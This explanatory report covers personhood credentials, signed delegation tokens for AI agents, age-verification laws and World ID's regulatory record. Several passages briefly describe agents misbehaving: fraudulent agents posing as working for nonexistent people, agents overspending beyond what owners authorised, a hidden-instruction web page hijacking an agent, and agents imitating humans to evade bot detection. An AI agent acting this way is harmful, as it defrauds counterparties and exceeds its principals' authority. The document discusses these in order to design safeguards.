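A credential holder can have a legitimate reason to let an AI agent use their account, such as booking a holiday, answering messages on a marketplace or buying concert tickets. A holder might also rent the account to a stranger, who may use it to run a scam. A site that admits humans and blocks machines would turn away the agent, although a real customer sent it, and would admit a scammer who typed every message by hand.

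Shops have a commercial reason to tell good agents from bad ones. Quartz cites a forecast by the consultancy Bain that agents could account for a quarter of American online shopping by 2030, and reports that many sites block agents because they can't tell which ones are good.

Online services therefore need to ask more specific questions than whether a visitor is a human or a machine: whether a person is behind the agent, who that person is, and what they authorised. A forum that limits accounts needs only the first answer. A bank must also know whose money the agent is moving. An airline about to charge $900 to a stored card should know whether the customer agreed to spend that much, because even an agent with a known and honest owner can buy something the owner never asked for.

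### Vouching for an agent

Adler and colleagues worry about agents that admit to being AI but pretend to work for somebody who doesn't exist. They imagine a marketplace called TradeHub, where people's agents post listings, haggle and arrange meetings. They propose that a credential holder vouch for each agent anonymously. If the agent does harm and the holder fails to put it right, TradeHub can suspend the holder, who then can't vouch for any agent there for some time.

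The site could also detect when several agents act for the same person. Someone who wants a $300 bicycle cheaply might send four agents to offer about $100 each, so that a fifth offer of $150 looks generous. If all five had to show the same service-specific pseudonym, the seller could tell that there was only one buyer.

The threat of suspension deters credential holders more the more they want to keep using the site. Someone who can make $5,000 from one fraud and never planned to return loses very little if suspended. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the victim can't easily sue either, because the credential doesn't reveal whom to sue.

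### Would unbacked agents come to look suspect?

The 2024 paper argues that vouching for agents could be useful even if it were voluntary, because of an effect economists call unravelling. Honest people verify their agents so that others will trust them more. Frauds then make up a larger share of the unverified agents, which gives the remaining honest people a stronger reason to verify theirs. Eventually, people treat the lack of a credential as a reason for suspicion.

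The paper offers theory for this but no data. An invented example shows what must be true for it to hold. Suppose 1,000 agents are each selling one $100 item, and 100 of them are frauds that never deliver. Buyers reduce what they will pay an unverified agent in proportion to the chance that it is a fraud. Verification is more trouble for some honest sellers than for others, and the table expresses that trouble in dollars.

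| Honest sellers still unverified | Frauds among unverified agents | Price cut | Who verifies next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10% | $10 | 450 people for whom it costs $5 |
| 450 | 18% | $18 | 300 people for whom it costs $15 |
| 150 | 40% | $40 | 100 people for whom it costs $30 |
| 50 | 67% | $67 | Nobody, because these 50 can't get a credential |

The process starts only if verification costs some people less than the price cut. If it had cost the first group $12 instead of $5, a $10 price cut would have persuaded nobody, and all 1,000 agents would have stayed unverified. In practice, a person enrols once and can use the credential for many sales, which spreads out both the expense and the time spent at a scanner or an office. Reuse does less to persuade people who object to an eye scan or don't believe the promise of anonymity.

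The argument also holds only if most honest people can get a credential. In the example, the last 50 honest sellers have no credential because they lack papers or live far from an issuer, so buyers treat them as probable crooks. If 400 honest sellers had no credential, the unfairness would be milder, because only 20% of unverified agents would be frauds, but buyers could infer little from a missing credential. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identification, so a marketplace that serves the whole world may be closer to the second case than one that serves only Denmark.

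A credential shows that a person exists, but that person may be dishonest. If 40 of the 100 frauds used their own credentials or rented someone else's, about 4.5% of verified agents would be frauds, compared with 55% of unverified ones. The credential would still be a useful signal, but buyers would be wrong to treat it as proof of honesty.

### A signed permission

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fuller scheme. The scheme lets a service confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, and check which user the agent represents and what that user has allowed it to do. Tobin South, the lead author, also worked on the 2024 proposal.

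It extends two standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets a calendar app read your airline bookings without getting your airline password. OpenID Connect, which is built on OAuth 2.0, is used by many "sign in with Google" buttons. Neither was designed for software that makes its own decisions. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, if a service applies OAuth to agents unchanged, the agents either reuse the user's token, which makes them look exactly like the user, or hold credentials that grant far too much access.

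South and colleagues would instead give the agent an identity of its own, in these steps:

1. The user signs in with an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed user ID token. This is the same token that people's logins already use.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider. An agent ID token identifies the agent and can also describe its abilities and limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens, lists what the agent may do, and gives an expiry date or a way to cancel it.
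4. The agent presents the tokens to a service.
5. The service confirms that the user and agent tokens are genuine, checks the user's signature and the expiry date, and allows only what the delegation token covers.

Because the delegation token refers to one particular agent, a thief can't just attach it to another. The agent's description can also help prevent mistakes. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that can read only text, working in a portal where a specialist has left a video assessment. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat. If the portal had been given a description of the agent's limitation, it could have prompted a human to watch the video.

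Writing down the permission is harder than signing it. A friend would understand "Find me a reasonable flight", but ordinary software can't enforce it. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate such instructions into fixed rules about which accounts and files the agent may use and how much it may spend. The user approves the rules, and conventional software enforces them. If a malicious web page tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agent still can't spend more than the limit. But the translation may contain mistakes, and a user who has to approve long lists of rules will soon stop reading them.

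The scheme also gives up some of the privacy that personhood credentials are meant to provide, because the identity provider handles the logins and can see which services a person's agents visit. South and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving each service a different pseudonym or using credentials that an agent can present without involving the provider. The user token also may not show that a distinct person exists, since it may be based only on an email account, and one person can open many of those. South and colleagues propose adding a personhood credential where this matters.

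Knowing whom an agent acts for is most useful when something goes wrong. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be bound by what their representative does if an outsider could reasonably believe the person had authorised it. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how this doctrine will apply to AI agents, and a signed permission would leave less room for dispute. They also discuss a case that Air Canada lost after denying responsibility for what its website's chatbot had told a customer.

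The record gets harder to follow when one agent passes a task to another. *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), an individual's draft that the IETF has not adopted as a standard, describes a car-rental service that receives a request from an agent two steps removed from the customer and run by a company the customer has never dealt with. The service needs proof that the customer granted the authority and that no agent along the way expanded it. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that could trace such a chain back to a person. There are several proposals, including *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025), which extends OpenID Connect, but the car-rental service and both agents would have to adopt the same one.

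### What services can check now

Web Bot Auth is a simpler approach in which an agent's software uses its operator's private key to sign each request to a website. This stops an unknown program from posing as a well-known company's agent. But a company may run agents for a million customers, and its signature doesn't show which customer a request came from or whether two requests came from the same customer.

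World's AgentKit, released in March 2026, ties agents to people who have had their irises scanned. The Kyoto developer bykamo describes setting it up in *I Bought a $100 Hat for $0*. The agent has its own pair of keys. Its owner scans a code with World's app, which produces a zero-knowledge proof that the owner has a World ID. A public registry called AgentBook then records the agent's address next to a number that stands for the owner. When the agent visits a service, it signs a new message, and the service looks up the agent's address in the registry. The owner never gives the agent the World ID.

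The hat came from a shop that gives one free to each World ID holder whose agent asks for it. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* explains that each verified person gets 100 free requests a month for a search service, shared among all their agents, after which the agents have to pay. According to Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity*, agents with valid proof get a browser that bot-detection companies recognise, and agents that pay but have no valid proof still get a standard one. So far, an agent without proof loses a perk at these services but isn't treated as suspicious, so its owner faces little of the pressure that the unravelling argument requires.

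The registry raises a privacy problem. Exa's service looks up an agent's address and gets an anonymous number that all the owner's agents share. bykamo noticed that the discount code for the hat ended in the same digits as the number recorded at registration. If AgentBook gives every service the same number for a person, as these accounts suggest, services can compare records and link the visits of that person's agents, though without learning a name. Registering a new agent for each service wouldn't prevent this, because the new entry would have the same number, but using a different pseudonym for the person at each service would.

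Neither Exa nor Browserbase describes any check on what the owner authorised, but some newer products focus on this. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that the software companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on tools to confirm that a real human approved certain actions by AI systems. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that a company called Token introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents in October. A fingerprint given for one purchase is better evidence of consent than a general permission given last month. But people who must approve everything tend to approve without looking, and an agent that keeps interrupting its owner saves little time.

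| Method | Is a person behind the agent? | Which person? | What did they authorise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Unknown | Unknown, but the operator is known | Unknown |
| Personhood credential | Yes | A pseudonym for each service | Unknown |
| AgentKit | Yes | A number that the person's agents share | Unknown |
| South and colleagues' tokens | Only if the identity provider checks | The user's account or identity | A signed list with an expiry date |

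### Buying two concert tickets

Suppose a fan sends an agent to buy two tickets for a concert. The ticket site allows two per person, and the fan is willing to spend $180 in total. A personhood credential and a delegation token could work together like this:

1. The fan's phone computes a pseudonym from the credential's secret and the name of the concert.
2. The phone makes a zero-knowledge proof that the pseudonym is correct, and ties the proof to the agent's public key and to a permission: two tickets, $180, until six o'clock on Friday. The secret never leaves the phone.
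3. The agent sends the proof to the site and signs the order with its own key.
4. The site checks the proof and the order, finds no earlier purchase under that pseudonym, sells two tickets and records the sale.

If the fan sends a second agent, it has to show the same pseudonym, so the site refuses it. Somebody who steals the agent's key before Friday could at worst buy two tickets at the fan's expense, and couldn't open accounts elsewhere in the fan's place. With Web Bot Auth alone, the site would know only that the order came from a certain company's agent. A tout could place 500 orders through that company, and the site would have to trust the company to count its own customers.

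The limit of two protects other fans, and the site wants to enforce it because they will complain if it doesn't. The $180 cap protects only the buyer, and a site that ignored it could sell the agent a pair of $400 seats. It would be safer for the buyer's payment company to enforce the cap. South and colleagues make the general point that a permission is only as reliable as whoever enforces it.

World already sells a ticketing tool called Concert Kit. According to Gizmodo, the company claims that its checks turned away more than 100,000 bot requests for a free concert, leaving the tickets to nearly 1,000 verified people. One program could have sent all those requests, so their number is a poor guide to how many touts there were. A tout could still collect tickets two at a time by paying enough real people to verify.

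### A verified account with software behind it

All this assumes that the agent identifies itself as one. A holder can instead verify an account and then give the login to a program, after which the site receives correct passwords and ordinary messages. Requiring a new proof every day wouldn't prevent this, because the holder can approve the request in a second and let the program continue.

One response is to let people use programs within their own quota, which *Clear Human Web* makes a design goal. It excludes only programs that nobody vouches for. The limit on each person still applies, whether the person or a program is acting.

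However, a quota meant for people may be too generous for software. For example, a forum with 10,000 members who may each post twenty times a day, but who average two posts, receives 20,000 posts a day. If a tenth of the members hand their accounts to agents that use the whole allowance, the total rises to 38,000, and software writes more than half of them. The forum may then have to lower the allowance for everyone, even though nobody has exceeded it.

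A site could instead invite agents to use a separate interface made for them. South and colleagues suggest doing this with a rule in robots.txt, the file that lists where crawlers may go on a site. Honest agents would have a reason to use the interface if it were faster than clicking through pages, but an agent that is useful because it passes for its owner would avoid it.

The other response is to forbid delegation and look for signs of it. Adler and colleagues give the example of a dating app that doesn't want verified members to leave their conversations to AI. They concede that the app would struggle to detect this, and suggest watching for accounts that are active at all hours. That would catch a careless user, but an agent can easily be set to stop for several hours a day, and better imitations of human behaviour have already defeated commercial bot detection. The rule may also wrongly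 catch members who work nights, or who rely on software because a disability makes typing or speaking difficult.

A ban on agents still makes sense where people come to interact with other people, such as on a dating site or in a support group. It gives the site grounds to remove an agent once somebody notices it, and the credential makes the removal last. For a shop or a public archive, a quota for agents seems better, since the harm comes from volume, which the site can measure.

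### Laws that make bots identify themselves

Some laws require disclosure regardless of a site's own policy. California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The original text applied this duty from 2 August 2026. This paragraph describes both laws as passed, and legislatures have been revising AI rules quickly. A US federal disclosure bill introduced in 2023 had not become law when Adler and colleagues wrote in August 2024.

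Both laws concern what people are led to believe. An agent that fills in a ticket site's order form deals only with other software, so neither law obviously covers it. They more clearly cover an agent that haggles with a human seller, but even then the seller learns only that the buyer's side is using AI. Adler and colleagues note that the disclosure rules they reviewed don't cover who is using the AI. The agents on TradeHub that pretend to work for nonexistent people could say they are AI in every message and still continue the fraud.

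## Who controls the issuers, and what that does to privacy and speech

An issuer of personhood credentials has considerable power over people even if it sees nothing of what they do online, because it decides who gets a credential. Websites and apps have a separate power to decide when to demand one. Both powers grow as credentials become more useful.

### Refusing and cancelling credentials

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, argues in *Verifying Trust in Digital ID Is Still Incomplete* (2025) that citizens will always be the weaker party when they need ID, because only their government can issue it. *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, by researchers at the browser company Brave, warns that credentials tied to central authorities can exclude people and create new points of control.

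If websites relied on digital driving licences, officials could cut someone off from much of the internet by cancelling their licence, according to *Papers, Please*, a Georgia Tech team's summary of its study of online age checks. The standard for these licences has to allow cancellation, because licences expire and states revoke them, but it doesn't specify how cancellation should work.

Unlinkability limits this power, because an issuer that can't tell who wrote a post can't cancel the author's credential for writing it. But the issuer can still act against someone it already knows by name, such as the leader of a protest. If it kept no record of which credential that person received, it would have to wait until they came to renew and then refuse. Short expiry dates limit theft and resale, but they also give the issuer frequent opportunities to do this. With monthly credentials, a critic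 could lose theirs within a month, though their existing accounts would keep working at any service that didn't ask for a new proof.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile government might suppress dissent by restricting credentials within its borders, for instance by keeping out the hardware that people need to enrol. In the MIT News interview, their co-author Tobin South said that having to prove in person that you are human could be frightening in a country where it is dangerous to travel. He proposed having a variety of issuers and an open protocol.

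A government can also create credentials for people who don't exist. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), an essay about digital IDs that use zero-knowledge proofs, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggests that a hostile intelligence agency might create millions of fake identities. A state that did this while refusing credentials to its opponents could make an online poll show a large majority of "verified people" in its favour. Foreign services could stop accepting that state's credentials, but then they would shut out its real citizens, including the dissidents.

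South's answer works only if dissidents can reach another issuer. A government can ban private issuers, and several have already restricted World, citing data protection. Vouching is harder to stop because it needs no office or scanner. However, if a vouching network records who vouched for whom, the police could use those records to learn who knows whom.

### How an optional proof becomes compulsory

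Adler and colleagues want services to keep their basic features open to people without credentials. They also say that enough people must have credentials for them to be useful, and suggest that governments consider subsidies and that phones come with credential apps preinstalled. These aims conflict, because once nearly everybody has a credential, a service loses few customers by demanding one.

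National ID systems have followed a similar path. Renée DiResta, a co-author of the 2024 paper, surveyed seven of them with CJ Larkin in 2025. In *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* (2026), they recall that people often signed up because they needed the ID for essential services.

Online age checks show how a requirement can spread across the web. In the 1990s the US Supreme Court struck down a law against showing "indecent" material to minors online, partly because websites had no effective way to tell a visitor's age. By 2022 legislators were arguing that the tools existed, and Louisiana passed the first state law requiring websites to check. Twenty-five states, with more than 40% of the US population, have since adopted such laws. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The Court called the checks a "modest burden"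 and considered the privacy risk low. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) concludes that compulsory checks are now a lasting part of American internet regulation.

This history suggests that private credentials may be easier to make compulsory, because courts weigh the burden that a check imposes and these credentials reveal less. Techdirt's *Privacy‑Preserving Age Verification Falls Apart On Contact With Reality* (2025) makes a related political argument, that people with very different aims are all supporting a surveillance infrastructure that will outlast any one administration.

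In *Papers, Please*, the Georgia Tech team's full paper, Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of American age-check laws. In August 2025 they loaded the home pages of the million most popular websites as if from Texas and Georgia, which required age checks, and from New York, which did not. They searched each page for code from known age-check companies, then analyzed the software of Yoti, the most common one.

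Researchers found age-check companies on more than 1,500 websites in each of the two states with a mandate. Yoti served over 60% of the sites that used age checks there, and the five largest companies together covered more than 70%, although dozens of companies compete. More than 500 sites also had the checks in New York, where no law required them. Most of those sites appeared to be covered by other states' laws, so those laws affected New Yorkers too.

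Yoti's checks could require a photo of the visitor's face, a government ID or credit card details, depending on the method. The software also collected detailed information about the browser and device, and Yoti passed some data to other companies that visitors had little reason to know about. When visitors used a credit card to show their age, the payment company Stripe learned which site they were trying to visit. Yoti says it has since fixed this, but the researchers have not confirmed the fix.

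Many sites ignore the laws. The team detected checks on only 13.7% of self-labeled adult sites in Georgia and 14.8% in Texas. The true figures may be higher, because the crawler visited only home pages and would have missed checks at login. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) found that most of the websites it studied in EU countries had no age check either, although the law required one. A few companies supplied most of the checks there too. Visitors who dislike showing ID can therefore go to a site that doesn't require it, which rewards sites for breaking the law.

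Adler and colleagues can reasonably reply that they warned in 2024 that institutions would turn to invasive identity checks without a private alternative. The age-check laws have produced many such checks. A forum that accepted a personhood credential would receive no face, name or card number. The study is therefore good evidence that a proof can become compulsory and that a few companies can dominate the market, but the data Yoti collects don't show what a well-designed credential would reveal.

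### Can cryptography stop services from asking too much?

In 2026 EFF argued that zero-knowledge proofs are no "silver bullet" for age checks. Techdirt quotes EFF's earlier objection that the proofs don't stop a service from requesting information it doesn't need or from asking repeatedly. Techdirt says the computer scientist Steven Bellovin has reached a similar position. In a 2025 article on digital ID, EFF wrote that little restricts what a service can ask for in places without comprehensive privacy laws, so legal protection matters as much as the technology.

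The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell age checks, replied that EFF's criticism concerned only bad or malicious deployment. It said a properly designed system can prevent an issuer from learning where people use their proofs and prevent services from linking visits. It called these "architectural and governance choices".

The association is right about the mathematics, but its reply doesn't resolve EFF's main worry. If privacy depends on design and governance choices, people need some assurance that the operator has made the right ones and will stick to them. For example, according to *Zero Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets*, Techdirt's reprint of EFF's article, the EU's age-check app was already rolling out with promises that its zero-knowledge proofs worked, although that feature was not yet switched on for general use.

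### Coercion and chilled speech

Adler and colleagues accept in their 2024 paper that people may speak less freely if they fear someone could connect their posts to their name, even if that fear is mistaken. Few people can check a cryptographic proof for themselves, and the paper lists as an open question how they could confirm an issuer's promises.

Some evidence shows that demanding proof drives people away. In *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offered 1,635 adults access to R-rated content without telling them the study's true purpose. When participants only had to tick a box stating their age, 99% did so, but only 23–27% completed the check when the site required a government ID.

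That is a large effect, but it concerns viewing rather than speaking. People may also have given up because their ID was in another room, not because they distrusted the site. A credential already on their phone would remove that inconvenience but not the distrust. Nobody seems to have measured whether people post different things when a forum requires a personhood credential.

Buterin's objection applies even if the cryptography works and everyone trusts it. Today an ordinary person can open about five Google accounts, and many people keep a pseudonymous account beside the one their colleagues know. If a social network allows only one account per credential, these people must choose which account to keep. Buterin expects most services to adopt that rule because it is convenient, even though the same cryptography could support several unlinkable accounts.

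Limiting each person to one account also makes coercion easier. The US government has begun requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and an employer could demand the same. Someone can reveal two accounts and keep a third secret only if nobody knows how many they have, which would be impossible if everyone were known to have exactly one. Buterin argues that allowing five would not solve this, because the official would demand all five.

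One technical defence is for the user and the service to compute each service-specific pseudonym jointly, using a secret from each. A border guard who obtained the user's secret would then need a forum's help to work out the user's pseudonym there. This makes coercion harder, but the forum has to take part in every calculation, and a government may be able to compel the forum too.

People's posts can also identify them. Identifying one person among eight billion takes only 33 bits of information, because halving the list of candidates 33 times leaves one. Word choice, posting times and favourite subjects narrow the list, and AI makes them easier to compare across sites. Buterin therefore wants people to be able to abandon a pseudonym and start again after a mistake.

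### A price that rises with each identity

Unlimited free identities would bring back Sybil attacks. Buterin's alternative is a gradually rising price, under which N identities cost N² in total.

He derives this from voting. Suppose votes are for sale and Alice has ten times as much money as Bob. She can buy ten times as many votes, and each vote is worth ten times as much to her because she has ten times as much at stake in the result. Her total benefit is therefore 100 times Bob's. If the benefit grows with the square of the number of identities, the price of acquiring them should too.

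If the first identity cost $1, the second would cost another $3 and the tenth another $19. In general, the Nth would cost 2N − 1 dollars.

| Identities | Total at a flat $1 each | Total at N² dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 3 | $3 | $9 |
| 10 | $10 | $100 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $100 million |

A person could therefore afford a few pseudonyms, but a fake crowd would be prohibitively expensive. Charging the right price is difficult because somebody has to establish how many identities the buyer already has without creating a record that links them. Even then, a buyer could recruit other people to buy their first identities at the low price. Buterin concedes that the ideal is hard to achieve.

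He recommends having many kinds of issuer, with none close to serving everyone. Most people could get some forms of ID easily and others only with effort, so each additional identity would tend to take more effort to get. An official couldn't know how many identities a particular person had. IPTF's *Resilient plural identity*, an Ethereum project's page that builds on the essay, cites Gitcoin Passport as a working example. Gitcoin Passport combines several weak signals about a person into one score, which helps keep fake participants out of grant rounds.

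This is close to what Adler and colleagues propose, even though Buterin criticises one-per-person systems. They still disagree over how exact the limit should be. Adler and colleagues want the number of credentials per person to be small enough for services to enforce limits, while Buterin wants it uncertain enough that nobody can demand a complete list. A service that accepts only one issuer counts people most accurately, but Buterin argues that it also exposes them most to coercion.

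### Which issuers people say they trust

Ide and Sharma (2025), in a study also titled *Personhood Credentials*, asked potential users who they would want to issue the credentials. In October 2024 they interviewed 23 people online for about 90 minutes each. Ten lived in the United States, twelve in the UK or the EU, and one in New Zealand.

Participants watched a video explaining personhood credentials, then discussed their use in banking, healthcare, social media, AI chatbots, government services and employer background checks. They also sketched designs they would like and answered a short survey about issuers and the data they would be willing to provide.

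Participants trusted governments most as issuers in all six settings, followed by non-profit organisations. Some accepted private companies for social media and chatbots. Participants preferred government ID as evidence for every use except these two. For chatbots, they preferred a phone number, followed by an iris scan. They may have chosen the iris scan because the researchers' chatbot example in the interview had used one.

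The same people worried about concentrated power. One feared that a small group of institutions holding everyone's information could later abuse it. Another refused to use a government credential on social media because it would add surveillance. A third had heard of World's iris scan but preferred email because she understood what an email provider keeps. These objections suggest that trust in a credential depends on where it is used, so someone might accept a tax office's credential at a bank but reject it on a political forum.

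A study of 23 people can show what worries people have, but not how common those worries are. This group was also unusual, since 87% had a university degree and 65% had a background in technology. None of them lived under an authoritarian government, where people might rank the state very differently. Larkin and DiResta think private issuers benefit from widespread distrust of government, but we can't tell from these interviews whether that holds for the general public.

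Some of the participants' designs would have weakened their privacy. One participant suggested that companies keep synchronised copies of people's documents so that each could notice misuse by the others. Another wanted to block credentials used from unfamiliar places, which would require tracking the holder's location. People's preferences are useful for deciding what an issuer must explain, but they are a poor basis for designing the system.

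### Selling the problem and the remedy

Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive of OpenAI, also co-founded Tools for Humanity, which led the initial development of World ID. OpenAI's models help make convincing fake people cheap to produce, which increases the demand for the proof of personhood that World ID offers. World, the project behind World ID, also gives people a cryptocurrency when they verify.

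The 2024 paper, whose authors include three people from OpenAI, discloses Altman's two roles in a footnote to its acknowledgements and states there that it does not endorse World ID or any other system. It also thanks a Tools for Humanity employee for contributing to the ideas and explaining how proof-of-personhood systems work.

These facts show a conflict of interest, but not that anyone wrote the paper to help World. Parts of it suggest otherwise, since its definition doesn't require biometrics and it argues against relying on a single issuer. Disclosure doesn't remove the incentive, though. The conflict would be much more serious if OpenAI's own products required a personhood credential and accepted only World's.

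Other supporters have interests too. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Balancing online trustworthiness and anonymity with personhood credentials* welcomed the paper by Adler and colleagues as a call to action for the Foundation's own industry, and noted that two of its members, Microsoft and SpruceID, had contributed. It also warned against overcorrecting for AI at the expense of privacy and civil liberties. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that tokens tied to a credential can create complicated financial relationships between issuers and holders.

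The age-check industry is a clearer example of a seller influencing the rules. Minocha and colleagues report that the Supreme Court justices relied on briefs from Yoti and the industry's trade association for technical information. Yoti compared an online check to a bartender looking at an ID, but the researchers point out that a bartender doesn't collect easily copied records of every customer and share them with other companies. During oral argument, Justice Alito cited Yoti as a provider with high privacy standards. The Court then upheld a law that creates business for Yoti.

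### Which safeguards are guarantees

Adler and colleagues propose several checks on issuers. Some can work even if the issuer turns hostile, while others rely on a court, a regulator or the issuer's own good behaviour.

| Safeguard | What the technology can guarantee | What depends on law or goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding use from the issuer | The issuer can't trace a properly made proof to its holder | Whether the issuer adopts such a design |
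| Several issuers | One service can check proofs from many issuers | Whether governments permit them and services accept them |
| Audits | Outsiders can check that everyone sees the same public keys | Whether auditors see all the issuer's records |
| Open code | Experts can check what the phone's software sends | Whether the issuer's servers run the published code |
| A right to leave | Holders can delete the secret on their phone | Whether the issuer deletes its own records |
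| Limits on when services may ask | Nothing | Everything |

The first safeguard is the strongest because it also protects earlier use of the credentials. If an authoritarian government replaces the democratic one that issued them, it can stop issuing credentials, but it can't look up where people used them before because no record was kept. Services can also check proofs against published keys without contacting the issuer, so the issuer can't choose which websites use the credentials. Adler and colleagues note, however, that some issuers may prefer to approve services individually, as India does for its national ID number, Aadhaar.

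It is less certain that there will be several issuers. Dozens of companies check ages online, but one serves most of the sites that verify age. Websites choose the age-check company, whereas people would choose their own issuer for a personhood credential. Services would also have a reason to accept several issuers, to avoid losing customers. But somebody has to decide which issuers to trust. *Clear Human Web* leaves open who should keep that list, how an issuer gets onto it and how quickly a dishonest one is removed. Adler and colleagues suggest a consortium modelled on ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, with governments and other groups sharing control.

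Audits and open code help most where outsiders can observe the system. The Georgia Tech team could examine what Yoti's software did in the browser but couldn't see everything it did on its servers. Yoti's privacy policies were also unclear and somewhat contradictory about how long it kept data. Estonia lets citizens see which officials looked at their records, when and why. An issuer could offer a similar log for its enrolment files, but it should never log where people use their credentials, because that would create the record the system is meant to avoid.

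A right to leave conflicts with the credential limit, because an issuer that erases all trace of a person can't recognise them if they enrol again. The issuer could erase the record after the old credential expires, so that nobody has two valid credentials at once, but this would still give banned users a fresh start.

Laws also protect people unevenly, so the same age check can leave very different records depending on where the visitor lives. Most American age-check laws require companies to delete identifying information afterwards, but Virginia's does not. Tennessee's requires them to keep at least seven years of "anonymized" records and to check visitors again after an hour. South Dakota makes it a crime to keep or sell the identifying data. Florida requires sites to offer an anonymous option run by a non-governmental company.

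Only law can stop services from making an optional credential mandatory. India's Supreme Court ruled that banks could not require Aadhaar details to open an account. Adler and colleagues ask whether services that are banned from demanding government ID should also be banned from demanding a government-issued personhood credential. Without such a ban, a service could use the credential to get around existing limits on ID checks.

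From 24 December 2026, EU rules will require a service to register before it can request data from an EU wallet. In *Clear Human Web*'s design, only the issuer would have to register, and any website could demand the issuer's anonymous tokens. This would spare small websites the paperwork and keep them from learning who their visitors are, but the registration rule would not limit how many websites demand proof that their visitors are human.

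## Which existing systems meet the definition

World ID comes closest to the 2024 definition of a personhood credential among the systems available in December 2026. It aims to give each person one credential, and it shows different pseudonyms to different services. The EU wallet could eventually reach far more people because it builds on records that states already keep. But most states have not released their wallets, and the software can't yet provide the anonymity or the one-per-person limit that the definition requires. Several other projects have good cryptography but check something easier than personhood, such as whether the visitor has a genuine iPhone.

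An issuer can limit each person to one credential and still do little to help a service count people. Suppose a state gives every resident one digital identity, but residents can generate new pseudonyms from it at any time. A forum that receives only the pseudonyms can't tell whether a thousand of them belong to a thousand residents or to one. A test of whether a system meets the definition should therefore cover what a service can check as well as how carefully the issuer enrols people.

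### World ID

About 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to company figures reported by Axios. At its 2023 launch, World planned to verify a billion people. It had reached less than 2% of that target, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Business Insider story. Tools for Humanity, World's main developer, had more than 500 employees when it began laying people off in June. Its head of information security and its head of legal affairs and privacy had already left. The World Foundation still raised $52 million in July by selling tokens to investors led by Pantera Capital, to fund World ID's expansion on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*).

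In October, World made its World ID app available in more than 150 countries, but installing the app doesn't verify that someone is a unique person. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) describes three kinds of proof. "Proof of Human" shows that the user is a unique person and still requires an iris scan at an Orb. "Proof of Presence" requires only a quick check with a phone, and "Proof of Attributes" confirms details such as age or nationality from a government document. Only Proof of Human comes close to meeting the definition, so a forum that wants to limit accounts would have to require it.

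Zoom is World's best-known new customer. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that verified people on a Zoom call can now appear with a small blue badge, and that Bain Capital and the fund manager VanEck are also adopting the technology. The two financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees. Before a call, the user's phone camera compares their face with the record made at the Orb, which makes a bought World ID much less useful.

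Zoom's badge is meant to show that a participant is human and is who they claim to be. A company might well want this identity check before an employee approves a payment on a video call, but it is not what Adler and colleagues proposed, and anonymity matters little when participants can see each other's faces and names. Tinder, which is extending a Japanese pilot to the United States, is closer to their proposal. None of these customers runs a large public forum, where one person posing as thousands does the most damage.

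World ID does well on the credential limit. It compares each newcomer's irises with those of everyone already enrolled, aiming for one credential per person worldwide, which is stricter than the definition requires. Its main weakness is that people have sold IDs after verification. For unlinkability, its basic proof gives each service a different pseudonym, as the definition requires. But AgentKit, its tool for AI agents, appears to undo this by giving every service the same number for a person's agents.

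### Regulators' orders against World

Regulators have objected mostly to how World enrols people and stores their data. Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA (2025), reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes as plain text from 24 July 2023 to 14 May 2024, and ordered it to erase iris codes. According to DL News' *Sam Altman’s World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations*, World replied that it had deleted the plain-text codes in May 2024, when it began splitting codes among several operators, but it did not know how many it had deleted. World appealed to a court in Ansbach in December 2024 and could keep operating during the appeal, but it later paused in Germany to overhaul its scanning stations.

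Spain and Portugal suspended World in 2024 after complaints that it was scanning minors. DL News reports that World has since resumed in Portugal. World postponed a planned return to Spain in February 2026 after the regulator issued a preventive warning about its use of iris and face data, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

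Thailand's regulator ordered World on 24 November 2025 to stop scanning irises and delete 1.2 million records, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection Committee investigation into World (formerly Worldcoin)*. It had found people's consent inadequate. Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics* reports that World paused its scans and planned to challenge the order in court. The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* lists earlier bans in Brazil, the Philippines, Indonesia and Kenya. Coinlive's *Thailand Orders Sam Altman’s World Project to Halt* adds that Colombia ordered a suspension and deletion in October 2025.

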